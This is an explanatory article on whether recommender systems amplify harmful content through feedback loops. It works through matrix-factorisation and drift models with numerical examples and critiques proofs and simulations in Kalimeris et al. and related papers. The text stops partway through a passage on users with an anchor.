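# When Recommender Systems Amplify Harmful Content Rather Than Correct It

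## What is the question, and how does a recommender learn from its users?

A recommender system is software that scores items for a particular person, shows that person some of them, and revises its scores according to how the person reacts. Recommenders fill social-media feeds, pick the next video on video sites, assemble playlists and choose which products appear on a shop's front page. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes a design that many commercial systems share. A moderation process first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast algorithm then narrows the remaining items, which can number in the billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A ranking model scores each candidate, typically by predicting how the user will react to it, and the system shows the highest-scoring ones, often after a further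 step that adds variety.

The predictions come from past behaviour, and what appears on the screen can affect later behaviour, so the user and the recommender form a loop. In August 2021 Facebook published a research post about this loop. According to the post, such loops "ought to be virtuous all the time", with the system working out what people like and supplying things that make their lives better. This can go wrong in two ways, according to the post. The system might give too much weight to interactions that do not reflect what the user really prefers, or the user's preferences might have drifted toward items that are bad for them in the long run. The research question was under what conditions recommenders would "respond to these changes and amplify preferences", making harmful recommendations more common. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues,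 2021) sets out the mathematics behind the post. Kalimeris was at Harvard, and the three co-authors were at Facebook.

The loop could reduce harmful content as well as amplify it. If a user scrolls past violent videos or flags them, a system that fits this data well ought to show that user fewer of them, and the faster it learns, the sooner it should do so. But the system mostly has behaviour to learn from, and people can watch things that they would have been better off without. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour in ordinary use that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. That correlation can have exceptions, and harmful content may well be one of them.

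### One turn of the loop

Kalimeris and colleagues posed the question for a matrix factorisation recommender, a design that became dominant in the late 2000s, around the time of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict users' ratings. Such a system describes every item by a short list of numbers, the item's features, and every user by a list of the same length, the user vector *u*. The method is still relevant to newer systems. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) explains that today's standard design uses one neural network to produce the user's numbers and another to produce the item's, but typically still compares the two lists by multiplying them, as matrix factorisation does.

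Suppose there are only two features and three videos. One feature runs from −1 (solemn) to 1 (funny), the other from −1 (gentle) to 1 (violent). A comedy sketch has features (1, 0), a lecture (−1, 0) and a street fight (0, 1). The system currently estimates the user's tastes as *u* = (0.5, 0.2), a moderate liking for comedy and a slight one for violence.

To get an item's score *s*, the system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The street fight scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. A score can be any number, so the system converts it into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), which equals 0.5 when the score is zero, approaches 1 as the score rises, and approaches 0 as it falls. For the street fight, σ(0.2) is 0.55, so the system predicts a 55% chance that the user will like the video if they see it.

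In this model, the system chooses which video to show by drawing one at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores through the softmax function. An item with score s gets a weight of e^(β*s), and its chance of appearing is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. When the steepness β is close to zero, the three videos have nearly equal chances. With β = 1, the comedy sketch appears 47 per cent of the time and the street fight 35 per cent. With β = 10, the comedy sketch appears 95 per cent of the time. As β grows without limit, the chance of showing the top-scoring video approaches 100 per cent.

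Say that β is 1 and the draw falls on the street fight. The user either likes it (*y* = 1) or does not (*y* = 0), where "like" stands for any positive reaction, such as a click or a completed view. The system now revises the user vector by gradient descent, which means that it takes a small step in whatever direction most quickly reduces its prediction error. Kalimeris and colleagues measure the error by the negative logarithm of the probability that the system had given to what actually happened, and for that measure the step has a simple form:

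new *u* = old *u* + η × (*y* − σ(*s*)) × item's features

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. With η = 1, the value used in most of the simulations, a like raises the second entry of the user vector by 1 − 0.55 = 0.45, from 0.2 to 0.65. Without a like, the entry falls by 0.55, to −0.35. The table shows how each reaction changes the next draw (percentages rounded).

| Video | Score | Predicted chance of a like | Chance of appearing now | After the user likes the fight | After the user does not |
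|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy sketch | 0.5 | 62% | 47% | 40% | 56% |
| Street fight | 0.2 | 55% | 35% | 46% | 24% |
| Lecture | −0.5 | 38% | 17% | 15% | 20% |

Each step changes the user vector, so it also changes the scores of videos the user has never seen. An action trailer with features (0.5, 0.5) would go from a score of 0.35 to 0.58 after the user liked one street fight video. If the prediction is right, the steps average to zero: 55 times in 100 the step is up by 0.45, and 45 times in 100 it is down by 0.55. The user vector moves steadily in one direction only if there is a gap between how often the user likes something and how often the system predicts they will. Explaining amplification therefore largely means explaining where that gap comes from and whether it closes.

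The model is greatly simplified. It shows one item at a time, records only a yes or a no, and keeps the items' features fixed. Stray and colleagues report that a modern ranking model may use dozens or hundreds of signals and typically combines the predicted chances of several kinds of reaction with other measures, such as the credibility of the source. The simplified model is therefore useful for thinking about a mechanism, but its numbers don't predict what will happen on any particular platform.

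### Why a user's behaviour might change

If the user used to like street fights about half the time and now likes nearly every one, the change has at least three possible explanations.

The user may have changed for reasons unrelated to the recommender, such as a friend taking up boxing. Kalimeris and colleagues allow for such outside causes in their description of the user, and Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) try to define them in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They call a shift "natural" if it would also have happened under a recommender that picks items at random, which they treat as an approximation to having no recommender.

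Alternatively, the videos may have changed the user, which is called drift. Kalimeris and colleagues give the example of someone who enjoys an article and so wants to read more like it. Carroll and colleagues hold that any recommender will have some influence on its users' preferences, but they noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much harmful or manipulative influence occurs in practice.

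In the remaining story, the user's tastes have not changed, and the system is misreading the clicks. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a party host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may have eaten them without thinking and hoped somebody would take the bowl away. Their model splits the user into an impulsive self, which moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and a reflective self, whose preferences they count as the real ones. A long session can then mean that the user is happy, or only that the impulsive self kept going. In their account both the host and the platform mean well, so the mistake does not require greed.

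In all three stories, the update rule receives the same *y* = 1, so the first like in the example above moves the user vector by 0.45 whichever story is true. A record of clicks alone therefore can't show which one is true.

It therefore helps to distinguish the user's tastes (the true chance of a like), the system's estimate of them (the user vector and the predictions it yields), and what the system shows. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) draws part of this distinction by separating two loops. In the first, recommended content changes the user's opinion, which becomes a weighted average of the old opinion and the content. In the second, the opinion stays the same, and recommendations produce new information that improves the system's estimate of the user. The second loop can correct an early mistake, but only if the new information is accurate, and the bowl of chips example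 gives reason to doubt that it always is.

People use "echo chamber" and "filter bubble" loosely, often for the same thing, and Stray and colleagues complain that the terms cover anything from users' own choices to the effects of algorithms. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) define them separately in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. An echo chamber is a change in a user's tastes, in which repeated exposure to an item or category of items strengthens the user's interest in it or aversion to it. A filter bubble is the limited selection of content that the recommender serves. Either can occur without the other. A very steep recommender could show one kind of video to a user whose tastes never change. To study the echo chamber alone, Jiang and colleagues imagine a catalogue with a single item, which leaves the recommender no choice to make.

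### Tracking, amplification and correction

Suppose the system in the street fight example already predicts correctly for the comedy sketch and the lecture. The boxing friend raises the user's true chance of liking a fight from 55 per cent to two in three, where it stays. Likes now come more often than predicted, so the second entry of the user vector rises gradually until the predicted chance is also two in three. At that point the score is about 0.69, the fight's share of recommendations has risen from 35 to 47 per cent, and the upward and downward steps cancel again. The system is only tracking the user, showing more violence because the user independently came to want more. The increase stops at a fixed point, a state in which further recommendations and reactions change nothing on average.

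Amplification means that the loop itself raises the share. Suppose no friend took up boxing, but each fight the user sees makes the next one a little more appealing. The recommender's estimate climbs toward the true chance of a like, but that chance is climbing too, so the two may never meet. The main theorem of Kalimeris and colleagues concerns whether they do.

The same rule can also correct the recommendations. If the user tires of fights, or comes to regret them and stops reacting, and the true chance of a like falls to one in three, the rule lowers the score to about −0.69 and the share to 18 per cent. The algorithm doesn't have to change, but the tiredness or regret has to show up in the feedback. If the user regrets the fights but keeps clicking, the system in this model can't detect the regret and so doesn't correct for it.

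It is hard to tell tracking from amplification by looking only at the share over time, because it rises in both cases. To distinguish them, we need to know how the same person's tastes would have developed without the recommender. Carroll and colleagues try to estimate this with a random recommender, but the estimate is imperfect because a random feed also influences people.

### What the studies count, and what they call harmful

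"Prevalence" has more than one meaning in this literature. Facebook's post first uses it for the share of harmful items among the recommendations people see, and a few paragraphs later for α, the share of problematic content among all the content available. α can stay the same for years while one user's recommendations fill up with harmful items. Here "prevalence" will always mean α.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, uses "prevalence" in yet another way in its public reports, to mean the estimated percentage of all views on the platform that were views of rule-breaking content. A prevalence of 0.2 per cent therefore means 20 views in every 10,000. This figure is a poor guide to what any one person sees. If one user in a hundred sees rule-breaking content in a fifth of their views, everybody else sees none, and all users have the same number of views, the total is still 0.2 per cent. Kalimeris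 and colleagues set α to 1 per cent in their simulations to match real platforms, citing a Facebook enforcement report. If that report measured prevalence as Meta now does, they used a share of views in place of a share of items.

Harm can also be measured across everything the user consumes, including items the recommender never showed. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) build their model around this total in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*. Their recommender never shows a harmful item. The user either accepts a recommendation or rejects it and makes an "organic" choice from everything available, including harmful items. If the user accepts 80 per cent of the time and a tenth of organic choices are harmful, then 2 per cent of all choices are harmful. If the user's tastes drift so that a fifth of organic choices are harmful, that share doubles to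 4 per cent, even though the recommender still shows nothing harmful.

The studies also differ in what they count as harm. In the platform experiment of Kalimeris and colleagues, it is borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules permit and which the paper describes as mild but potentially a problem after repeated exposure. Chee and colleagues count a film as harmful if the film database IMDB rates it "Severe" in any one of five categories, among them violence, profanity and frightening scenes, so profanity alone is enough. In other studies, the harmful content is extreme politics or material about self-harm. Stray and colleagues discuss radicalisation, in which a few people break with mainstream norms and may turn to violence, as well as the case of a person with an eating disorder who asks for dieting videos. Unlike a film's rating, which is the same for every viewer, the harm of a dieting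 video depends on who watches it. The video may be harmless to most people but dangerous to this person, and a system that scores videos by the chance of a click could still rank it highest for them.

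## Is a slight drift in users' tastes enough to cause amplification?

Kalimeris and colleagues argue that a slight drift in taste is enough to make a user's preferences grow more extreme unless somebody intervenes, even with an ordinary recommender built only to predict well. When watching street fights makes them more appealing, they argue, the system's estimate of the user's taste never catches up with the actual taste. The proof is short and depends mostly on how the paper defines a user.

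### A user who runs ahead of the prediction

The recommender in the paper is the one from the worked example, to which Kalimeris and colleagues add a rule for the user's true chance of liking an item. They assume that people tend to reinforce the opinions they already have, so an item with a positive score appeals to them slightly more than the system expects, and an item with a negative score slightly less. A "drift function" sets how strong this tendency is at each score *s*:

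r(*s*) = K × *s* × e^(−*s*²)

The constant K, about 2.33, rescales the function so that it stays between −1 and 1. At a score of zero there is no drift, because the user has no opinion to reinforce. The drift peaks at a score of about 0.71 and falls to 0.09 by a score of 2. According to the paper, it fades because somebody with a firm opinion of an item is unlikely to change that opinion much.

The paper calls a user "γ-sensitive" if this equation holds at every step and for every item:

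true chance of a like − predicted chance = γ × m(*s*) × r(*s*)

The sensitivity γ lies between 0 and 1. The factor m(*s*) is the largest drift that keeps the true chance between 0 and 1, which is 1 − σ(*s*) for a positive score and σ(*s*) for a negative one. If γ is 0.5, an item with a score of 0.3 has a predicted 57 per cent chance of a like and a true chance of 71 per cent. An item with a score of −0.3 has a predicted chance of 43 per cent and a true chance of 29 per cent.

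The left-hand side of the equation is the gap from the earlier example. Here it always has the same sign as the score, so the user likes or dislikes each item more strongly than the system predicts.

### Two videos and one taste

The smallest case has one feature, running from −1 (gentle) to 1 (violent), and two videos, a nature film at −1 and a street fight at 1. The user vector is then a single number. In this example, it starts at 0.3, a mild lean toward violence, with γ = 0.5, η = 1 and β = 1.

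Kalimeris and colleagues follow the average step over both videos and both possible reactions. The probability that the user likes the fight is 0.136 higher than predicted, which raises *u* by 0.136 on average. The probability that the user likes the nature film is 0.136 lower than predicted, but the film's feature is −1, so the two minus signs cancel and *u* again rises by 0.136 on average. Either way, *u* goes from 0.30 to 0.44, and the calculation repeats from there.

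| Step | *u* | Predicted chance of liking the fight | True chance | Fight's share of recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 57% | 71% | 65% |
| 1 | 0.44 | 61% | 77% | 71% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 65% | 82% | 77% |
| 3 | 0.77 | 68% | 84% | 82% |
| about 53 | 2.00 | 88% | 89% | 98% |

In the first step, the system raises its prediction by 3 points, about a quarter of the original gap. The true chance rises by 6 points in the same step, so the gap widens. Later the drift fades and the prediction comes close to the true chance, but by then the fight takes up nearly the whole feed.

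The system doesn't need to favour fights for *u* to grow. Both videos raise *u* by the same amount, so a system that showed them at random would arrive at the same values of *u*, while the last column would stay at 50 per cent. In this example, the drift and the learning rule make the estimate more extreme, and the steepness β determines how much the feed changes in response.

A much weaker drift still brings *u* to 2. With γ = 0.01, this takes roughly 2,700 steps, and the true chance never differs from the prediction by more than about a third of a percentage point, which no user would notice.

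### The proof

With many items and many features, the average step is a sum over all the items. Each item contributes its features, multiplied by its chance of appearing and by its gap:

average change in *u* = η × sum over items of (chance of appearing × gap × features)

At a fixed point this sum has to be zero. To see when that can happen, multiply the sum by *u*, in the same way as for scores. An item's features multiplied by *u* give its score, so the result is

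sum over items of (chance of appearing × gap × score)

Softmax gives every item some chance of appearing, and the gap has the same sign as the score, so each term is positive unless the item's score is zero. Positive terms can't cancel, so the sum is zero only if every item scores zero.

Lemma 1 assumes that the item features span the space, so the only user vector that gives every item a score of zero is *u* = 0. This vector is a fixed point because the system predicts a 50 per cent chance that the user will like any given item, and the user, who has no opinion to reinforce, likes exactly half of what they see.

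Lemma 2 concerns the norm of the user vector, which is its length and a rough measure of how strong the estimated tastes are. After an average step, the squared norm equals

old squared norm + 2η × (the sum of positive terms above) + (length of the step)²

If *u* starts anywhere other than zero, the second term is positive and the third can't be negative, so the norm grows at every step. The paper's proofs use the eigenvalues of a matrix, but they rest on the same fact. A user with any lean at all therefore moves away from *u* = 0, so that point doesn't attract nearby user vectors.

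Under mild drift, a fixed point exists for a user with no preferences. Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021) put this more loosely in *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, the Facebook post quoted earlier, where they wrote that no fixed point exists.

This argument used only the sign of the gap, not the precise formula for the drift. Kalimeris and colleagues leave open how wide the class of users without a stable fixed point is, and the algebra gives at least a partial answer. The norm grows for any user who always runs ahead of the prediction, however small the gap and whatever the shape of the drift. If the user is always milder than predicted, small enough steps shrink the norm toward zero, and the system corrects itself. The lemmas are therefore more general than the paper claims, and whether the system amplifies depends almost entirely on whether real users run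 ahead of the prediction.

### A taste defined by the system's estimate

The paper defines drift as the difference between a person's tastes and the system's current prediction of them, whereas the word ordinarily means a change in the person's tastes over time. The equation gives the true chance of a like for every item from *u* and γ alone.

If engineers freeze the recommender by setting η to zero, *u* stops changing, and so do the user's tastes, even if the user keeps watching street fights. In this model, watching videos changes a person's tastes only while the system is learning, which doesn't fit the paper's own example of the reader and the article. The equation also has no term for outside causes, such as a friend taking up boxing, although the paper's text allows for them.

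More importantly, the system in the model can never be wrong about which way a user leans. If an ordinary recommender mistakenly gave street fights a score of 0.2 for a user who hates them, the user would repeatedly refuse them and the score would soon fall. The model can't represent this user, because a positive score implies that the user's true chance of liking the content is above 50 per cent and above the predicted chance. It therefore rules out by definition the most familiar kind of correction, in which a system overestimates somebody's interest and then lowers its estimate.

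At any one moment, the gap may be only the latest small shift in the user's tastes, which the system hasn't yet detected despite having tracked the user well for some time. But the definition applies at every step, so a new gap opens as soon as the system has closed part of the old one. This continues forever, and nothing pulls the user back toward where they started.

The paper also describes sensitivity loosely, as a bound on how far the user can deviate from the prediction, but the formula is an equality and the proofs need it to be one. A user who matches the prediction exactly would satisfy the bound, but that user's gap and average step would both be zero, so the user vector would not move.

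### How far does the growth go?

Lemma 2 shows only that the norm increases, and it could increase at every step without ever passing a certain limit. Kalimeris and colleagues list the speed of the growth among their open questions.

With a constant learning rate, the growth in the two-video example has no upper limit, but it becomes extremely slow because the drift function falls off steeply at high scores. *u* reaches 2 after about 50 steps, 3 after nearly 8,000 and 4 after about 12 million. This slowdown comes too late to help the viewer much, since the fight already makes up 98 per cent of recommendations at *u* = 2.

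The paper states that its results hold for any choice of learning rates, but a shrinking rate can limit how far *u* rises. Suppose the rate starts at 1 and halves at every step, so the rates add up to 2. In the two-video example with γ = 0.5, the gap is never more than about 0.174, so *u* can rise by at most 0.35 in total, and a user who starts at 0.3 never gets past 0.65. The norm still grows at every step, consistent with Lemma 2.

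The same holds whenever the learning rates have a finite sum. The norm can then grow only by a limited factor, so a user vector that starts close enough to zero stays close to it. That makes zero a stable fixed point by the paper's definition. The formal corollary still holds, because it rules out only asymptotic stability, which would require nearby user vectors to converge to zero. But the introduction's claim that no stable fixed point exists is true only if the learning rates don't shrink too fast.

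### Does every score grow?

The norm describes the user's tastes as a whole, but somebody worried about harmful content wants to know about one category. A growing norm doesn't settle what happens to the score of any particular video. Lemma 3 is supposed to fill this gap. It applies when engineers have first transformed the item features to be uncorrelated and equally spread, which is a common preparatory step. The paper writes this condition as XXᵀ = I, where X is the table of all item features. According to the lemma, every nonzero score then moves further from zero and keeps its sign, so a slight liking would always become a stronger one.

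The last step of the proof is wrong. When the system learns from one item, the scores of similar items also rise, and the scores of items that point the other way fall. The change in an item's score therefore depends on its own gap and on the other items' gaps. The proof drops the other items' contributions. Dropping them requires XᵀX = I, which means that every item is at right angles to every other, but the lemma assumes XXᵀ = I. The two conditions are the same only when there are as many features as items. The paper's synthetic simulations mostly use 15 features and 100,000 items.

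Three items are enough for a counterexample. This one isn't from the paper, but readers can check it with the formulas above. The items lie in a two-dimensional feature space, each at a distance of √(2/3) from the origin, in directions 0, 120 and 240 degrees, so XXᵀ = I. The user vector has length 1 and points at 31 degrees, with β = 1, γ = 0.5 and η = 1.

| Item | Score before | Chance of appearing | Score after one average step |
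|---|---|---|---|
| A (0 degrees) | 0.700 | 57% | 0.770 |
| B (120 degrees) | 0.014 | 29% | −0.008 |
| C (240 degrees) | −0.714 | 14% | −0.762 |

The user slightly likes B at first and slightly dislikes it by the end. B is almost at right angles to the user's tastes, so it has hardly any drift of its own. A appears most often and the user likes it more than predicted, which turns the user vector toward A and away from B.

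A weaker result than Lemma 3 does hold. When XXᵀ = I, the sum of the squared scores equals the squared norm of the user vector, so by Lemma 2 it must grow. In the example, the average absolute score rises from 0.476 to 0.513. Scores become more extreme overall, but individual scores can shrink or change sign. A slight liking for street fights might not grow if the user also had a much stronger liking for something that pointed the other way.

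The proof of Lemma 3 has the same limitation that the paper criticises in the earlier model by Jiang and colleagues. In that model, the system learns nothing about similar items from a reaction to one item, although this kind of recommender is designed to do so. The proof works only when all the items are at right angles to one another, and in that case the system also learns nothing about the other items from a reaction to one.

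### What the simulations add

Kalimeris and colleagues acknowledge that features are often correlated in practice, and they use simulations to study what happens when they are. For the synthetic runs, they generated 100,000 items with 15 features each. In one version the features were spread evenly between −1 and 1, and in another a small minority of items stood for problematic content. Users started with weak tastes, with each entry of the user vector between −0.3 and 0.3. Each run lasted 200 steps and was repeated ten times with different users.

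They also took starting points from real ratings, using MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and a similar collection of song ratings released by Yahoo. They picked the 50 users with the most ratings from each, which left 10,208 films and 982 songs, and counted a rating of at least 3.5 out of 5 as a like. Matrix factorisation turned these ratings into user vectors and item features, and the simulation then ran for 750 steps.

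The norm rose in all four datasets. The average predicted chance of a like moved toward 1 for items with positive scores and toward 0 for items with negative scores. Recommendations also concentrated on the 5 per cent of items that best matched the user's initial vector. Users with a higher γ changed fastest. The number of features made little difference in most cases. In the version with problematic content, however, the user vector hardly moved in some runs, because users started with such high scores for that content that it already dominated their recommendations.

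These results support the average version of Lemma 3 in cases that the proof doesn't cover. They are less informative about people, because even in the MovieLens and Yahoo runs, the real users supplied only the starting positions, and the drift equation generated every reaction after that. If the equation misdescribes how people respond, so do the simulations. The average scores also don't show what happened to individual items. The authors sorted the items into liked and disliked again at each step, so an item like B would move from one group to the other.

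Most of the runs use the average step, which no real system can take because users give one reaction at a time. A single reaction can easily reduce the norm. In the earlier example with *u* = (0.5, 0.2), passing over one comedy sketch lowers the norm from 0.54 to 0.23. The paper therefore repeats the simulations with 30 random recommendations per step and a learning rate of 0.1. The norm still grew in every dataset, but the narrowing of recommendations was less evident. It varied so much between runs that the paper describes it as very sensitive to where the user started.

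### Drift that settles down

Kalimeris and colleagues treat a stable fixed point as the desirable outcome, one that would rule out echo chambers. They reason that nothing is reinforcing the user's preferences any more at a fixed point. That is correct, but reinforcement may already have changed those preferences by then, and later models show how this can happen.

In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) model the user's tastes and the system's estimate of them separately. Each recommendation moves the tastes part of the way toward the recommended item, whether or not the user likes it, and the system tries to learn the changed tastes. Because the tastes always move toward some item, they can't end up further out than the items, and at least one fixed point always exists. At any fixed point, the estimate matches the user's tastes.

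If these equations are applied to the nature film and the street fight, with a steepness of 2 and a user who starts at 0.3, the user's taste for violence rises on average to about 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, and stays there. A mild preference has become a near-total one, even though the system has completely caught up with the user.

Two reviews of feedback loops describe populations that become stable but polarised. In an example from De Pasquale and colleagues, opinions lie between 0 and 1, and a small initial difference between two groups grows until the population settles into this state. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* reports the same outcome when users average recommended content into their opinions. Both examples reach the stable fixed point that Kalimeris and colleagues were looking for, but with the polarisation that it was supposed to exclude.

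*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022), like the 2021 paper, has tastes drift toward what a person already likes and away from what they dislike. In this model, if a system keeps showing everybody the same item, each person's tastes end up aligned with either that item or its exact opposite. So amplification doesn't depend on tastes growing without limit, and the missing fixed point in the 2021 paper isn't what makes its result worrying.

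None of these works re-examines the 2021 proofs. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2021 paper only as an example of softmax choice, and users in its model keep part of their initial opinion at every step. Kalyanaraman and Weinsberg, two of the four authors from 2021, later worked on the model of Chee and colleagues, which similarly pulls a user's tastes back toward an inherent starting point. Chee and colleagues prove that under certain conditions these tastes have exactly one fixed point.

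## Which kinds of user behaviour stop the loop?

Facebook's post claims that a recommender can amplify preferences "for certain user behaviors", which leaves open how many people behave that way. The models differ mainly in whether anything pulls a user's tastes back once they have moved. Jiang and colleagues give the simplest version of this test. Suppose a recommender keeps showing one item, and the user's interest in it, μ, follows a fixed rule:

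new μ = (1 + k) × old μ + b

If k is 0.1 and b is 0, an interest of 1 grows by 10 per cent at each step and passes 100 after 49 steps. If k is −0.1 and b is 0.2, the interest closes a tenth of its distance to a balance point of 2 at each step, wherever it starts. An interest settles when k lies between −2 and 0, and runs away when k is positive unless it starts exactly at the balance point. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the user's dynamics decide whether interests run away, and that the recommender can only speed this up or slow it down.

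### Users who reinforce their own tastes

Real users are less regular than this, so the two main theorems of Jiang and colleagues assume that the interest changes by a random amount at each step. The distribution of that amount can depend on the current interest, μ. F(μ, 0) is the probability that the interest does not rise from μ.

Theorem 1 requires a threshold μ° with two properties. For every μ ≥ μ°, F(μ, 0) < 1, so a high interest always has some chance of rising. For every μ ≤ μ°, F(μ, 0) > 0, and a continuity condition on F turns this into a real chance of falling. The interest is then "weakly degenerate":

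limsup |μ_t − μ_0| = ∞ with probability 1

In words, it eventually passes every limit, though it may come back in between.

Theorem 2 adds that no single change exceeds some fixed size c, and that the average change is above some ε > 0 when μ is large enough and below −ε when μ is negative enough. The interest is then "strongly degenerate", which means that it goes to plus or minus infinity and stays away:

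lim |μ_t − μ_0| = ∞ with probability 1

Weak degeneracy is less alarming than it sounds. Suppose a user's interest loses a tenth of its value at every step and then receives a normally distributed shock with a standard deviation of 1. The interest is pulled strongly back towards zero and stays within about 4.5 units of it 95 per cent of the time. But because the shocks have no upper limit, the interest will eventually exceed any given level, so it meets the conditions of Theorem 1. Only Theorem 2, which has a condition on the average change, distinguishes users whose interests keep moving away from zero from those whose interests only fluctuate.

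In the simulations of Jiang and colleagues, a user with interest μ in an item clicks on it with probability σ(μ). A click raises μ by δ, and a missed click lowers it by δ. At μ = 1, the user clicks 73 per cent of the time, so with δ = 0.01 the interest rises by 0.0046 on average, and Theorem 2 applies. According to the paper, it follows that the interest in every item goes to infinity. However, they drew δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so about half the items have a negative δ, and clicking on one of these makes the user less interested. For these items, the average change at μ = 1 is negative, which pulls the interest back towards zero. With δ = −0.01, the interest ends up hovering within about 0.2 of zero. It is still weakly degenerate, but Theorem 2 doesn't cover it.

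The simulated user therefore had both self-limiting and self-reinforcing interests, but the self-limiting ones gave little protection. Every recommender except the random one soon narrowed its recommendations to the five most strongly reinforced of the 100 items, so a user who tires of most items can still end up in the loop because of the few they don't tire of.

Kalimeris and colleagues model users who always respond more strongly than the system predicts, so nothing counteracts the loop. The model's sensitivity parameter γ was varied between 0.2 and 0.8, but in the two-video example from the previous section it affects little besides the speed of the loop. The user vector takes about 135 steps to go from 0.3 to 2 when γ is 0.2, about 53 when it is 0.5 and about 33 when it is 0.8.

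A reinforcing user doesn't need unlimited tastes. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, users drift toward what they like and away from what they dislike by a rule called biased assimilation, which the authors took from research on political opinions. The user's tastes *p* and the item *q* are both lists of numbers with length 1, and multiplying them gives the alignment, which runs from −1 to 1. After each recommendation, the tastes become

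*p* + η × (alignment) × *q*

and the model then rescales them to length 1. (Here η is the size of the change in the user, not in the system's estimate.) If the recommender repeats one item, the proof in the paper gives the alignment a_t after t recommendations:

1/a_t² − 1 = (1 + η)^(−2t) × (1/a_0² − 1)

Suppose the item is a street fight, η is 0.1, and the user starts with an alignment of 0.1, barely any interest. The alignment reaches 0.25 after 10 recommendations, 0.56 after 20 and 0.90 after 32. A user who starts at −0.1 reaches −0.90 just as quickly. (These figures use the exponent −2t, which follows from the recursion in the paper's proof. Proposition 1 prints it as −t, which would double the number of recommendations.) The second user's growing dislike would help a recommender that learns from reactions to stop showing fights, so under this rule a very small difference in starting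 taste determines whether the recommender amplifies the content or corrects it.

People might also become harder to influence as they see more. The same paper covers a user whose step size shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and this user still ends up aligned with the repeated item. With steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the alignment goes from 0.1 to 0.9 in 20 recommendations. The steps would have to shrink much faster to prevent this. If they started at 0.1 and halved each time, the alignment would never get past about 0.12. Such a user escapes the loop without any pull back, because their tastes become fixed before the recommender can move them far.

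A newer model of reinforcing users only appears to contradict the test. In *When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (Tang, Huang and Sang, 2025), users have a confirmation bias, so they react more favourably to whatever matches their existing tastes, and nothing pulls those tastes back. The paper claims to prove that recommendations inevitably become less diverse, but it also gives a condition under which the model converges. The inevitability proofs assume that users have no general tendency towards positive or negative reactions. The convergence condition divides by the strength of that tendency, so it can't hold in the same case.

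The condition also seems to be wrong where it does apply. With a single category of items, no social influence, a step of 0.1, a confirmation bias of 1, a steepness of 1 and a positive tendency of 0.1, the authors' linear equation becomes

new taste = 1.1 × old taste + 0.01

This meets the stated condition (the left-hand side is 0.18 and must be below 1), but the taste still grows by more than 10 per cent at every step from any positive starting value. The model therefore gives no reason to think that reinforcing users' tastes will stabilise on their own. It also uses a single vector for both the user's tastes and the system's estimate of them, so it can't represent a system whose estimate is wrong.

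### Users who are erratic or forgetful

People click by accident, have odd moods and lose interest in things. *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems* (Khritankov and Pilkevich, 2021) adds randomness and forgetting to the model of Jiang and colleagues, with δ now drawn between 0 and 0.01.

In the first version, random noise raises or lowers the user's interest just before each decision to click. The noise averages zero, and the interest provably still grows without limit if the recommender eventually keeps selecting the same items. At an interest of 1, noise of up to 3 in either direction cuts the chance of a click from 73 to 65 per cent, and noise of up to 10 cuts it to 55 per cent. Because the chance stays above one half, clicks outnumber missed clicks and the interest rises on average. In simulations of 2,000 steps, more noise slowed the growth but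 did not stop it.

In the second version, the user sometimes loses interest altogether. At each step, with probability q, the interest drops back toward a starting value, keeping only a fraction s of what it had built up. For a user with a positive starting interest, and again assuming that the selected items stay the same, the authors give this limit:

expected interest < (average δ) × (1/((1 − s) × q) − 1)

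If the average δ is 0.005 and a full reset (s = 0) happens with probability 0.01, the limit is 0.005 × 99, or about 0.5. On average, 99 steps have passed since the last reset, and the interest rises by an average of at most 0.005 per step. An interest of 0.5 corresponds to a 62 per cent chance of a click. The formula omits the value the user returns to after a reset. This doesn't matter when that value averages zero, as it does for fresh draws in this model, but a user who always returned to an interest of 0.8 would stay above 0.8.

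The limit depends heavily on how often people reset. If the probability of a reset is 0.001, the limit rises to about 5, which allows a 99 per cent chance of a click and so would hardly help anybody. Khritankov and Pilkevich suggest that a reset might happen when a user has satisfied an interest, acquired a competing one or changed their plans outside the system. They offer no measurements and leave q and s for others to estimate from real behaviour.

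*Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2024) models a user who forgets gradually. The user picks from a menu, and the appeal of each item depends on the user's past choices, with older choices counting for less. If each choice loses 1 per cent of its weight per round, a choice made 100 rounds ago counts 37 per cent as much as the latest one.

This kind of forgetting moves the user toward whatever they have chosen recently, which may not be where they started. Suppose somebody makes 1,000 choices that include no street fight videos, then chooses 100 of them in a row. Those videos make up 9 per cent of the user's memory if all choices are remembered equally, but 63 per cent if the user forgets 1 per cent per round. Agarwal and Brown prove that if appeal rises roughly in proportion to familiarity, and memory is short compared with the whole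 interaction, an algorithm can in the long run do about as well as if the user had chosen nearly any mix of items the platform wanted. Forgetting therefore makes people easier to steer, either toward harmful content or away from it.

### Users with an anchor

An anchor is a set of inherent tastes to which the user tends to return. It makes a stationary state possible because the pull gets stronger as the user moves further away, until it balances the push from the recommendations. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model a user's opinion as a number between −1 and 1. Without social influence, a user who clicks moves to

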